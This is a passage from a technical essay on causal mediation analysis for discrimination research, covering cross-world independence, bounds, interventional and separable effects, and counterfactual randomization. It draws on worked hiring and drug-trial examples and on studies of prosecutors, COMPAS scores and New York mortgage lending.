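Gaebler and colleagues reply that selection need not prevent an analyst from measuring discrimination at a later stage. A prosecutor learns an arrested person's race from the case file, after the arrest, so the prosecutor's perception cannot have caused the arrest, even if the arrest was discriminatory. Their estimand is the average change in charging decisions among arrested people if the prosecutor perceived them as Black instead of white. It has the same formula as the controlled effect among recorded stops, but X now stands for the race the prosecutor perceives.

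Analysts can estimate the effect of perceived race on a prosecutor's decisions by assuming subset ignorability. This means that among arrested people with the same recorded details, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perception. The assumption holds if the analyst has all the information the prosecutor used, even if the police discriminated in ways nobody recorded.

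They tested this in a simulation where police discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. When the analyst had the reports, the estimates were accurate at every level of discrimination in arrests, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Without the reports, the analyst underestimated discrimination by prosecutors, and the intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

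Gaebler and colleagues also examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, the estimated effect of being Black was −0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.2. The data lacked some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers calculated whether an omitted factor could reverse the sign of the estimate. A factor as strongly related to race and charging as the alleged offence would reverse it, but one only as strongly related as criminal history would not. In their most extreme scenario, the true effect could exceed 13 percentage points. They conclude that perceived race had a limited effect on charging in this county. That conclusion is reasonable only if the missing evidence was much less important than the alleged offence.

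An estimate for prosecutors also leaves out anything the police did, such as exaggerating a Black suspect's conduct in a report, just as the direct effect for the hiring manager left out the recruiters' harsh marking. In the county's drug-possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate, but 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

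The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different situations. Knox and colleagues had in mind the case where one officer decides both whether to stop someone and what to do next. Gaebler and colleagues concede that use of force is hard to study in that case, because it is difficult to imagine the officer's perception of race changing between the two decisions.

Suppose people in x1 have heard that a company is hostile, and only the strongest of them apply. If recruiters judge strength at interview and do not record it, an estimate based on the company's files will understate the penalty for belonging to x1. If the company decides from application forms alone and the analyst has every form, the analyst can correctly estimate the penalty among applicants, but the estimate will leave out everyone whom the company's reputation kept from applying.

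## The cross-world assumption behind the natural and counterfactual effects

An analyst who has dealt with hidden confounders and has comparable people in both groups still needs cross-world independence to compute the natural and counterfactual effects. For every mediator value m,

Y(x1, m) ⊥ M(x0), given Z

In the hiring example, among applicants from the same region, whether an applicant would have obtained the credential as a member of x0 must be independent of how they would fare as a member of x1. The assumption is called "cross-world" because it involves two incompatible worlds, one where the applicant belongs to x0 and one where the same applicant belongs to x1.

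### Three models that no trial can tell apart

No randomised trial that gives each person one value of X can check this assumption. An example based on Pearl's story about a drug and aspirin proves it. A trial assigns patients at random to take the drug (x1) or not (x0). M = 1 means that a patient takes aspirin, and Y = 1 means that they recover. Nobody recovers without the drug, so Y(x0, m) = 0. For patients on the drug, taking aspirin is like the toss of a fair coin, M(x1), unrelated to anything else about them. Three models agree on all of this but differ in how M(x0) relates to Y(x1, m):

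- In model A, M(x0), Y(x1, 1) and Y(x1, 0) are independent fair coins.
- In model B, a hidden fair coin U, perhaps some feature of body chemistry, determines all three: M(x0) = U, Y(x1, 1) = U and Y(x1, 0) = 1 − U. The drug cures patients only if they do what they would have done without it, whether that is taking aspirin or avoiding it.
- Model C swaps the two recovery values, so Y(x1, 1) = 1 − U and Y(x1, 0) = U. The drug cures patients only if they do the opposite of what they would have done without it.

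Suppose the investigators randomise only the drug. In all three models, half of the patients without the drug take aspirin, and none recover. Half of the patients on the drug take aspirin, and half recover whether or not they took it. If the investigators also randomise aspirin, half of the patients on the drug recover with or without aspirin. The investigators could also record whether each patient was about to take aspirin before overriding that choice. For patients on the drug, the choice reveals only an irrelevant coin toss. For patients without the drug, it reveals U in models B and C, but none of these patients recover, so U has no observable effect on their recovery.

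These trials therefore give identical results in all three models, however many patients take part. Yet the natural direct effect takes three different values.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, with or without aspirin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

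A version of the drug that left patients' use of aspirin unchanged would cure half of them in model A, all of them in model B and none in model C. The mediation formula gives 0.5 for all three models. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the counterfactual direct effect in either group is also 0.5 in model A, 1 in model B and 0 in model C.

The drug can have an indirect effect through aspirin even though it doesn't change the share of patients who take aspirin, and aspirin doesn't change the share who recover. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that an indirect effect also depends on whether the people whose mediator changes are the ones for whom the mediator matters. In model B, half the patients change their use of aspirin when they take the drug, and every one of them changes it in the direction that stops the drug from working.

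The other version of the direct effect, with mediators held at their values under x1, is 0.5 in all three models. Identifying it requires a different independence assumption, between Y(x0, m) and M(x1). A trial can establish this independence here only because nobody recovers without the drug, so Y(x0, m) is constant and therefore independent of M(x1).

Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, state the general principle behind this kind of proof. If two models imply the same evidence but different values for a quantity, the evidence doesn't determine that quantity. They also give an algorithm that uses a causal graph to find which counterfactuals can be determined from experiments. If the graph allows for a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the algorithm fails on the nested outcome, Y(x1, M(x0)).

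When there are only two groups, however, Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments can reveal how members of one group would have fared in the other. Suppose an experiment could show that the invented company would hire 28% of all applicants if everyone belonged to x1. The company hires 25.6% of actual members of x1, who are half the pool, so it would hire 30.4% of the other half if they belonged to x1. Such experiments therefore can't reveal the counterfactual direct effect because its outcome is nested, not because it is restricted to actual members of a group.

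A trial could distinguish the three models if it gave the same person both values of X. Investigators would observe whether a patient takes aspirin without the drug, restore the starting conditions, and then give the drug while controlling whether the patient takes aspirin. No trial can do this with a person's upbringing, though a real x0 applicant's form could list a different religion.

### Two readings of the same graph

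A causal graph doesn't always make clear whether an analyst has assumed cross-world independence. The graph for the drug trial, for example, has arrows X → M, X → Y and M → Y and no hidden causes. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that this graph can represent two different models.

Pearl reads the graph as a set of structural equations with independent error terms. The term U_M contains everything that determines a person's mediator under either value of X, so it fixes both M(x0) and M(x1). Likewise, U_Y fixes all four values of Y(x, m). If U_M and U_Y are independent, both mediator values are independent of all four outcomes, which implies cross-world independence.

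Robins reads the same graph as a single-world model, which requires Y(x, m) to be independent of M(x) only when x is the same in both. In principle, a trial can check this by assigning X, noting the mediator value that would have followed, setting the mediator to m and testing whether the noted value predicts the outcome. Models B and C pass this check, so they satisfy Robins's reading of the graph, though not Pearl's. Under Robins's reading, the graph therefore identifies the controlled direct effect but not the natural one.

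Assuming independent errors is restrictive, though it sounds mild, partly because ordinary regression models include a similar assumption. Wang and colleagues measure how much it rules out, using a graph with the same shape as the one for religion, credential and hiring. When each variable has two values, seven yes-or-no facts describe a person: X, the two values of M(x) and the four values of Y(x, m). There are therefore 128 possible types of person, and specifying how common each type is takes 127 numbers. Assuming that nothing confounds the credential and hiring within a religious group reduces this to 123, while assuming independent errors reduces it to 19.

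Independent errors therefore add 104 restrictions, and an analyst who wants only the average effect of the credential on hiring needs none of them. This comparison slightly overstates what Pearl's model adds, because Robins's model of the whole graph also assumes more than that one no-confounding condition. Counted the same way, Robins's model has 113 free parameters, so 94 of Pearl's restrictions are strictly cross-world. Identifying the natural direct effect uses only two of those 94: M(x0) must be independent of Y(x1, 1) and of Y(x1, 0).

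### An intermediate confounder, even a measured one

Cross-world independence can fail even when all the error terms are independent. In the earlier variation on the hiring example, religion influences university attendance, L, which influences both the credential and hiring. Suppose that the company hires 20% of applicants without the credential, whatever their religion or education.

University attendance depends on religion and on an error term, U_L, which covers factors such as ability and family income. M(x0) depends on whether the applicant would attend university as a member of x0, and Y(x1, m) depends on whether the same applicant would attend as a member of x1. U_L affects attendance in both cases, so M(x0) and Y(x1, m) are related.

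Recording who attended doesn't solve the problem. Steen and Vansteelandt derive an expression for the nested outcome that shows why. In the notation used here, it is

E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = Σ_l Σ_l′ Σ_m E[Y | x1, l, m] P(m | x0, l′) P(L(x1) = l, L(x0) = l′)

The company's files contain everything except the last term, the share of people with each combination of attendance under x1 and x0. The files show that the company hires 48% of x0, and that 50% of x0 and 25% of x1 attended. They don't show the share of people who would attend under both x0 and x1, and the natural direct effect depends on that share.

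| People who would attend university as members of x1 | Average nested outcome | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| All of them would also attend as members of x0 | 36.5% | −0.115 |
| Half would also attend as members of x0 | 32.5% | −0.155 |
| None would attend as members of x0 | 28.5% | −0.195 |

The last case is far-fetched, but neither the records nor a trial that gives each person one value of X could exclude it. CDE(1) is −0.15 in every case, and the sequential formula recovers it. An analyst would get −0.055 by leaving university out and using the mediation formula, or −0.02 by treating university as an ordinary confounder. Both answers are outside the possible range.

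Researchers call a variable like L a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. The direct effect includes the path from religion through university straight to hiring, so university attendance must take its value under x1 along that path. The indirect effect includes the path from religion through university to the credential, so university attendance must keep its value under x0 along that one. More generally, Steen and Vansteelandt explain that in a graph without hidden variables, and with independent errors, an effect along a chosen set of paths can be computed if and only if no variable directly influenced by X begins both a path inside the set and a path outside it.

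Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, contrast this with ordinary confounding. An applicant's region of birth is the same in both worlds, so adjusting for the recorded region accounts for it in both. University attendance may differ between the worlds, and the records show it in only one.

They discuss two responses to a measured intermediate confounder. One is to assume that L(x0) and L(x1) are independent, which gives the middle figure in the table, −0.155. That assumption is hard to believe for university attendance, because an able applicant from a rich family would be more likely than most to attend in either group.

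The other response is to make university a mediator alongside the credential. The mediation formula then gives −0.025, because half of x0 hold the credential and the company penalises equally educated credential holders by 5 percentage points. This removes the recanting witness, but the influence of religion on hiring through university no longer counts as direct. An analyst who wanted to include that influence can still only place the effect between −0.195 and −0.115.

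### Cross-world confounders

Cross-world independence can fail even when there is no intermediate confounder, though researchers often treat it as meaning only that there is none. Andrews and Didelez give a medical example in which X is knee replacement surgery, M is whether a patient over 50 walks at a normal speed, and Y is quality of life. Suppose some patients carry a genetic marker that damages the knee joint and makes them walk more slowly. Surgery replaces the joint, so the marker then has no influence on walking. But the marker also interferes with healing, so carriers have worse scars after surgery, which lowers their quality of life.

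The marker influences M(x0) and Y(x1, m), but not M(x1) or Y(x0, m). Among patients who have surgery, it affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among those who don't, it affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. It therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group, and the ordinary conditions all hold. Yet patients who would walk slowly without surgery are more likely to scar badly if they have it. Andrews and Didelez call such a variable a cross-world confounder. They invented this marker, but they cite studies linking genes to walking speed in later life and to scarring.

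The example also depends on knee scars not slowing people down. If they did, scarring would be an unrecorded intermediate confounder, and we couldn't identify the controlled direct effect from the data either.

Andrews and Didelez tested how much error a cross-world confounder could cause by comparing the true natural effect with the value from the mediation formula under 327,680 combinations of parameters. When they measured quality of life on a continuous scale, the error reached 3.3 points, or about three times the standard deviation of the random variation in the outcome. This ratio is large partly because they set that standard deviation at one point, on a scale where walking speed alone could change the score by up to 20. When they classed quality of life as either good or poor, the error never exceeded about 0.04. In the worst case, the formula gave −0.017 when the true effect was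 −0.055, which is still a large error relative to the effect.

With more extreme parameters, which they considered implausible for knee surgery, the error reached 0.18. (A table in the paper lists it as 0.10, but the published equations and parameters give 0.18.) Under those equations, the true effect is about −0.10, but the formula gives about +0.08, which is in the wrong direction.

A similar story fits the original hiring example without changing any figure in its table. Suppose half the applicants in each group and region are sociable. Members of x0 usually obtain the credential through personal contacts, so all the sociable ones would hold it, compared with 60% of the others. Members of x1 obtain it through a written exam, where sociability doesn't help. Recruiters accept the credentials of x0 applicants without question, but they interview x1 credential holders and prefer the sociable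 ones. They hire 70% of the sociable interviewees and 30% of the others in region Z = 0, and 50% and 10% in region Z = 1.

| | Value from the formula | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CDE(1) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Natural direct effect | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Counterfactual direct effect for x0 | −0.112 | −0.072 |
| Counterfactual direct effect for x1 | −0.208 | −0.168 |

The formula overstates the penalty because the people who would hold the credential as members of x0 are disproportionately sociable, and recruiters penalise sociable people less. The error would disappear if sociability raised an x1 applicant's chances equally with and without the credential. Likewise, the simulation with a continuous outcome had no error unless the marker changed how much walking speed mattered after surgery. The direct effect for members of x1 with their actual credentials, −0.104, is also correct, because sociability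 influences neither who holds the credential in x1 nor how the company treats applicants as members of x0.

Lai and colleagues argue that cross-world independence is violated because mediators are missing from the model, and that analysts can approximately satisfy the assumption by including enough of them. Their argument fits the university example better than this one. Religion doesn't influence sociability, and surgery doesn't influence a patient's genes, so sociability and genes aren't missing mediators. An analyst who recorded sociability could adjust for it like any other confounder. Adding scarring as a mediator would change which effects count as direct, just as adding university did.

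### Pearl's defence

According to Pearl, researchers neglected natural effects after Robins and Greenland pointed out in 1992 that experiments could not generally measure them. Interest revived in 2001, when Pearl published conditions for computing these effects from data. Pearl accepts that nobody can test those conditions, but argues that they make sense to scientists and differ little from the claims of "no common causes" that causal analysts routinely make.

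Pearl asks researchers to judge how each variable arises and draw a diagram accordingly. They can then use rules for tracing paths through the diagram to determine whether two potential outcomes are independent, which most would find very hard to judge directly. In a 2019 interview, Pearl said that models of this general kind capture the sort of scientific knowledge that empirical researchers have.

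The examples in this debate support the defence more than one might expect. A doctor who asked whether anything influences both walking speed and quality of life could find the genetic marker without thinking about other worlds. By asking the same question, one would also find sociability in the hiring example and U in models B and C. Good reason to believe that nothing influences both the mediator and the outcome is therefore also good reason to accept cross-world independence, provided there is no intermediate confounder. To accept the ordinary condition and reject the cross-world one, a critic normally has to suppose a hidden cause that affects the mediator only under x0 and the outcome only under x1, and such causes, though they may exist, are unusual.

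A trial that randomises both X and M can expose a mistaken claim that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome, but according to course slides from the University of Washington, no plausible experimental design can get around the cross-world condition. In model B, trials would confirm every number that goes into the mediation formula, yet the formula would still give 0.5 when the true effect is 1.

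So it matters why an analyst believes the ordinary condition. Pearl's argument works if the analyst believes that nothing influences both variables, because that reason also justifies the cross-world condition. It doesn't work if the analyst relies on estimates from records having matched the results of a trial, because a cross-world confounder would not have affected the match. The first reason is hard to defend because the mediator is typically not randomised, and Steen and Vansteelandt therefore consider independent errors "almost guaranteed to be violated" unless researchers adjust for common causes of the mediator and the outcome.

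Hiring can be an exception. Suppose a company decides from application forms alone, assigns each form to a recruiter at random, and gives the analyst every form. If the analyst treats everything on the form that religion could have influenced as a mediator, U_Y contains only facts about the company, such as which recruiter read the form and the recruiter's mood. These facts are unrelated to how the applicant got a degree or credential, so cross-world independence is believable for the reason Pearl gives. The direct effect then excludes any influence of religion through the contents of the form. If the company also interviews applicants, recruiters respond to traits that may have shaped the applicants' education, and the analyst has to record those traits or explain why they don't matter.

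## Ways to avoid or test the cross-world assumption

An analyst who cannot defend cross-world independence can calculate a range of possible values for the natural direct effect, estimate a similar effect that does not need the assumption, or find an experiment that measures the nested outcome, Y(x1, M(x0)), directly.

### Bounds

When the mediator and the decision each have two values, the data limit the average nested outcome even without cross-world independence. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show that it must lie between

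Σ_m max{0, P(M = m | x0) + P(Y = 1 | x1, m) − 1}

and

Σ_m min{P(M = m | x0), P(Y = 1 | x1, m)}

Subtracting P(Y = 1 | x0) from each gives the bounds on the natural direct effect. If there are confounders, the analyst does this at each value of Z and then averages the results.

The formula comes from the limits on how much two groups can overlap. Suppose a share p of the population would have M = m as members of x0, and a share q would succeed as members of x1 with M = m. The share of people in both groups must be between p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. Cross-world independence would make it exactly p × q.

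In the three drug-trial models that are indistinguishable in any trial, p and q are both 0.5 at each value of M, and nobody recovers without the drug. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1. Models C and B reach these bounds, so the same evidence cannot support a narrower range. The controlled direct effect is 0.5 in all three models.

The original hiring example gives narrower ranges.

| | With cross-world independence | Without it | Without it, if the credential never hurts |
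|---|---|---|---|
| Natural effect, region Z = 0 | −0.08 | −0.22 to +0.18 | −0.22 to −0.02 |
| Natural effect, region Z = 1 | −0.24 | −0.42 to −0.02 | −0.32 to −0.22 |
| Natural effect, all applicants | −0.16 | −0.32 to +0.08 | −0.27 to −0.12 |
| Counterfactual effect for x0 | −0.112 | −0.26 to +0.14 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Counterfactual effect for x1 | −0.208 | −0.38 to +0.02 | −0.30 to −0.18 |

Among applicants from region Z = 1, the natural effect must be negative whatever the relationship between M(x0) and Y(x1, m). For all applicants together, its possible values include zero.

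The last column adds the assumption that holding the credential never causes an x1 applicant to be rejected. Every range then excludes zero, but the added assumption can be wrong too. In the earlier version of the example where recruiters prefer sociable people, they hire 10% of unsociable x1 applicants from region Z = 1 with the credential and 20% of those without it. The true natural effect in that region is −0.20, which is outside the range in the last column.

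Andrews and Didelez calculated bounds for their knee-surgery simulation. When the true effect was −0.055, the bounds were −0.42 and +0.57. They recommend reporting even bounds this wide, because the width shows how much a precise answer depends on the cross-world assumption rather than the data.

These bounds are still valid only if no hidden variable confounds the mediator and the decision within a group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* drops that assumption. An algorithm first searches for causal graphs that fit the data, and the researchers discard any that contradict background knowledge. A second algorithm then draws thousands of models that fit both a remaining graph and the data, including models with hidden confounders, and calculates the effect in each. The researchers report the range that contains 95% of the results.

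In data from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5 out of 10. When applied to these data, the method estimated a spurious effect of between 23.5 and 27.7 points, and direct and indirect effects of exactly zero. The direct and indirect effects had to be zero because the graph connects race to the score only through hidden common causes. The standard fairness model has an arrow from race to the score, so an analyst who started with it could have found a direct effect in the same data.

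For age, the graph did allow a direct effect. One calculation put the effect of being over 30 between −23.5 and +0.1 points, and another, for the whole population, put it between −0.4 and +9.8 points, so even the direction is unclear. These ranges are narrower than worst-case bounds because they leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models.

### Interventional direct effects

The interventional direct effect replaces each person's own M(x0) with a random draw, G, from the values of M(x0) among people with the same Z:

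IDE = E[Y(x1, G)] − E[Y(x0, G)]

In the hiring example, everyone would enter a lottery with an 80% chance of winning the credential. The effect is the company's hiring rate if it then treated everyone as a member of x1, minus its hiring rate if it instead treated everyone as a member of x0.

For people from region z, the first average is

E[Y(x1, G) | z] = Σ_m E[Y(x1, m) | z] P(M(x0) = m | z)

The derivation of the mediation formula needed cross-world independence to reach the expression on the right. Here the independence follows from the lottery, because a random draw cannot be related to how anyone would fare. The remaining steps are the same, so the mediation formula also gives the interventional effect.

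The result is −0.16 in both the original example and the version with sociable applicants. The natural effect in the version with sociable applicants is −0.12. The two effects differ there because a lottery would give the credential to sociable and unsociable people equally often.

The interventional effect differs from the weighted controlled effect of −0.12 only because it weights the controlled effects by the credential rate of x0 (80%) instead of the rate of the whole pool (60%). An experimenter could measure the interventional effect using forged application forms, with the credential on a random 80% of them.

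An analyst can also compute the interventional direct effect from records when an intermediate confounder, such as university attendance in the earlier variation, is measured. The sequential formula gives the average outcome at each credential status, and half of x0 hold the credential, so the interventional direct effect is 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.075. The natural direct effect in that variation lies between −0.195 and −0.115, so the interventional effect cannot equal it.

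The interventional effects also don't add up to the total effect in this case. The indirect effect, E[Y(x1, G1)] − E[Y(x1, G)], where G1 is a draw from the values of M(x1), is −0.05. Adding the direct effect gives −0.125, but the total effect is −0.145. The lottery changes who holds the credential as well as how many people do. Graduates in group x0 usually have the credential and are also the people the company most wants to hire, so the company hires 48% of the group as things are but would hire only 40% if a lottery assigned the credential.

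Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, raises a more basic problem with the indirect version, which can differ from zero even when nobody has an indirect effect. For example, suppose a company hires every applicant it treats as a member of x0. Half of all people are confident, and nobody records who they are.

- Confident people have an even chance of obtaining the credential, and religion makes no difference to whether they do. As members of x1, they get the job only if they hold it.
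- The others would always obtain the credential as members of x0, but have an even chance as members of x1. As members of x1, they never get the job.

No one loses a job because religion affected their credential, since the people whose credential depends on religion are not the people whose hiring depends on the credential. Yet 75% of people would hold the credential as members of x0 and 50% as members of x1, and holding it raises the x1 hiring rate by 50 percentage points. The interventional indirect effect is therefore (0.50 − 0.75) × 0.50 = −0.125.

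Miles quotes Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, who anticipated such cases but thought them extremely unusual because they require that no one be affected at both stages. But Miles proves that even if some people are affected at both stages, the interventional indirect effect can still have the wrong sign when there is an intermediate confounder.

A non-zero interventional direct effect does show that religion affects some of the company's decisions. If the company would treat every applicant the same way in either group at every credential status, every controlled effect would be zero, and so would their average. But the affected decisions may concern people with a credential status they would never have had in practice. In model C, for example, the natural direct effect is zero for every patient, while the interventional direct effect is 0.5.

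The indirect version can still be useful for policy. Miles describes a variant, proposed by VanderWeele and Robinson in 2014 for research on disparities, that does not require changing anyone's race. It measures how much a disadvantaged group's outcomes would change if its members received mediator values at random from another group's distribution. In the invented company, raising group x1's credential rate to 80% by lottery would raise that group's hiring rate from 25.6% to 31.2%.

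### The New York mortgage study

*Decomposing Discrimination* uses interventional effects to study 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Here Y = 1 means denial, so a positive effect harms Black applicants. After adjusting for the income and racial make-up of the neighbourhood, the study estimates a total effect of race of 7.9 percentage points. It attributes about 77% of this to financial mediators (debt relative to income, loan size relative to property value, income and credit score) and 23%, or 1.9 points, to a direct effect. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

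The study describes the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. To support this, it claims that its method works even if unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. It also claims that the interventional direct effect cannot exceed the natural one if greater financial distress never makes a denial less likely.

Neither claim is correct. The proof of the first replaces E[Y(x, m) | x, z] with E[Y | x, m, z], the denial rate among applicants who actually have those finances. That step requires Y(x, m) to be independent of M within each group, and a hidden cause of finances and denial would violate this condition. Miles lists the condition among the assumptions for interventional effects. In the earlier variation where motivation affected both the credential and hiring, the same formula gave a direct effect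 of +0.067 for a company that ignored religion.

A counterexample disproves the second claim. Suppose half of all applicants own a business, which the data do not record. If applicants were white, the business owners would have high debts and the others low debts. If they were Black, three-quarters of each group would have high debts. Lenders deny only Black applicants who have high debts and no business, so more debt never makes a denial less likely. If lenders treated everyone as Black but debts stayed as they would have been for white applicants, nobody would be denied, because everyone without a business would have low debts. The natural direct effect is therefore zero. But if high debts were instead assigned to a random half of applicants, lenders treating everyone as Black would deny the quarter who had high debts and no business, so the interventional effect is +0.25.

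The mortgage records also lack credit scores, so the study infers them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for the rest. The inferred scores therefore depend partly on the lending decision, although a mediator should precede it. If a lender rejects someone because of race but cites poor credit, the study will record a low credit score and may count the rejection as an indirect effect. The study also treats neighbourhood as a confounder, but notes that race may influence where people live. According to the study, reclassifying neighbourhood as a mediator would probably reduce the direct effect.

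The estimate is fragile even without these problems. According to the study, an unmeasured confounder could explain away the 1.9 points if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.1 would bring the confidence interval's lower end to zero. If the recorded variables account for everything that affects both finances and denial, 1.9 points is an estimate of the average controlled effect of race among people with the finances of white applicants. It is not a lower bound on the natural effect.

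### Separable effects

Robins and colleagues noticed that Pearl's examples, such as the drug that does not cause headaches, justify the natural direct effect by changing the treatment, without intervening on the mediator. They give a similar example in which nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes cause them without affecting blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is then the difference in heart attacks between smoking nicotine-free cigarettes and not smoking.

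They propose making this change to the treatment the definition of the effect. The analyst splits X into a part that acts on the mediator, X_M, and a part that acts on the outcome by other routes, X_Y. In the existing data, the two parts always have the same value, because people either smoke ordinary cigarettes or do not smoke. The separable direct effect is

SDE = E[Y(X_M = x0, X_Y = x1)] − E[Y(X_M = x0, X_Y = x0)]

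The definition contains no nested outcome and does not require anyone to set the mediator. The mediation formula gives the correct value if, among people with the same values of any confounders Z, changing X_Y does not alter the distribution of M, and changing X_M does not alter the distribution of Y among those who also share the same value of M.

Researchers could test both conditions in a trial with four arms, one for each combination of X_M and X_Y. In the aspirin story, a headache-free drug would make such a trial possible, and its cure rate would distinguish the three models that no trial of the original drug and aspirin could separate.

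Another of their examples shows what a test might involve when the two parts are less obvious. X is participation in an invented trial, M is taking the drug ivermectin for river blindness, and Y is poor eyesight nine months later. The trial assigns the drug at random and gives participants access to a clinic that treats its side effects. People outside the trial decide whether to buy the drug and cannot use the clinic. An unrecorded willingness to accept treatment affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who uses the clinic inside it, so cross-world independence fails. Experiments that vary only participation and the drug would not reveal this failure, but opening the clinic to people outside the trial could, because access to the clinic is the part of participation that acts on eyesight.

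The obvious way to split religion, sex or race is to separate what the decision-maker perceives, X_Y, from what shaped the person's life before the decision, X_M. If X_Y = x1 and X_M = x0, a recruiter would see the applicant as a member of x1, but the applicant would have grown up as a member of x0.

The condition on X_Y is easy to accept for this split, because a recruiter's perception comes too late to affect who holds a credential. The condition on X_M is harder to accept, because it requires an applicant's upbringing to affect the decision only through the recorded mediators. In an interview, upbringing may also show in the applicant's accent, manner or confidence. A hidden trait can violate the condition too. In the version with sociable applicants, if recruiters took credential holders from region Z = 0 for members of x1, they would hire 55% of those who grew up in x0 and 50% of those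 who grew up in x1. Like cross-world independence, the condition on X_M is much more plausible if the company decides from forms alone.

Splitting the attribute also shows how to treat university attendance. Robins and colleagues prove that, without hidden variables, existing data determine the separable effects if and only if no variable depends directly on both parts of X. The company's perception cannot affect who went to university, so attendance depends only on upbringing and belongs among the mediators, as in the earlier calculation that gave −0.025. An analyst who wanted to count religion's influence through university as direct would have to split religion differently.

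Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, find that the separable indirect effect has a weakness like the one Miles identified. It can be non-zero although nobody's outcome changes through the mediator, even when the conditions that a trial can test hold, because those conditions concern distributions across a population. To exclude this, an analyst has to assume that X_Y never changes any individual's mediator and that X_M never changes any individual's outcome except through the mediator. The separable and natural effects are then equal, but no trial can confirm the assumption. Chen and Lin see this as a trade-off between an effect that describes mediation and one whose assumptions researchers can test. In hiring, the order of events ensures that X_Y never changes any individual's mediator, which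 is the first part of the assumption.

### Counterfactual randomization

If perception is one part of the attribute, an experimenter may be able to change how real people are perceived. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call this counterfactual randomization. The experimenter randomises the value of X that goes into a chosen mechanism, such as a hiring decision, while the person's real X still determines everything else.

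One of their examples is an audit of a camera system that issues speeding tickets. The colour of a car might affect the system's decisions directly. It might also affect the car's speed, because other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors take footage of blue cars and edit the colour to red. The cars in the edited footage still travel at the speeds they reached as blue cars. With blue as x0 and red as x1, the share that receives tickets is therefore

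E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | X = x0]

This is the nested outcome for members of x0, and the experiment measures it directly. The auditors do not need cross-world independence or any assumption about what else affects speed and tickets.

In hiring, the experiment would use the real applications of x0 members but list their religion as x1. The change in their hiring rate, −0.112, would be the counterfactual direct effect for x0. In the version with sociable applicants, the real applicants would also have to attend the interviews. The experiment would then give the true effect of −0.072, which the formula does not.

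Making the opposite change to the applications of x1 members would measure the direct effect for them with their actual credentials, −0.104. It would not measure the counterfactual direct effect for x1, −0.208, which depends on the credentials they would have had if they had grown up in x0. To estimate that effect, or the natural effect for all applicants, the analyst must assume that x0 members from the same region provide a fair comparison. That assumption fails in the earlier case where x1 members tend to grow up far from an exam centre. Counterfactual randomization removes the need for cross-world independence in all three calculations, but only the effect for x0 can be estimated without assumptions about confounding.

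Raghavan and Bareinboim also give a general criterion for which counterfactual distributions an experiment could sample. They assume that each mechanism can act on a person only once, so a company cannot judge the same applicant afresh under different conditions. The analyst lists every variable that helps produce the outcomes of interest, along with the value of X under which each arises. Given enough experimental control, sampling is possible if and only if no variable appears on the list in two different versions.

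The nested outcome Y(x1, M(x0)) meets the criterion in the original example because it requires only one version of the decision and one of the credential. It fails in the university variation if religion's influence through university counts as direct, because it then requires two versions of attendance, one under x1 for the decision and one under x0 for the credential. The criterion also rules out the earlier question of which rejected x1 applicants the company would have hired as members of x0, since that requires two decisions about the same person. An auditor may be able to obtain both decisions if the decision-maker is a computer program that always gives the same answer to the same input, because the program can process two versions of one application.

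"Enough experimental control" can be a demanding condition. The criterion allows an experimenter to change the religion that shaped someone's education separately from the religion a recruiter sees, which nobody can do for an adult. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), which uses the same theory to study how an agent should choose actions, likewise cautions that a counterfactual can be precisely defined mathematically without being available to an experimenter.

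In Raghavan and Bareinboim's fairness example, a college uses one model to screen candidates for admission and another for scholarships. The college worries about candidates who pass the admissions screen but are refused financial aid, and wants race to make no difference to the refusal. To check this, it needs the admissions decision a candidate would receive as a member of one race and the scholarship decision the same candidate would receive as a member of another. It can get both by sending the two models the same CV under different names.

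They compared this approach with the usual one of changing the name for both models together. In 1,000 simulations, they trained the models with a penalty for unfairness based on the usual experiment, and nearly half of the resulting pairs of models had a true disparity of more than 5 percentage points. When they based the penalty on the experiment with separate names, the models almost always met the fairness requirement.

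The example works only if the name is the only sign of race on a CV, as Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge. If the CV also lists a historically Black college, changing the name gives the models conflicting signals, and the experiment measures the effect of the name alone. Removing the college would solve that problem but would also change a mediator that must stay the same. Experiments on human recruiters also raise an ethical problem, because a real applicant could lose a job when the form shows a different religion. An auditor of an automated system can avoid this by submitting altered copies of old applications.

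## How much of the causal graph each effect requires

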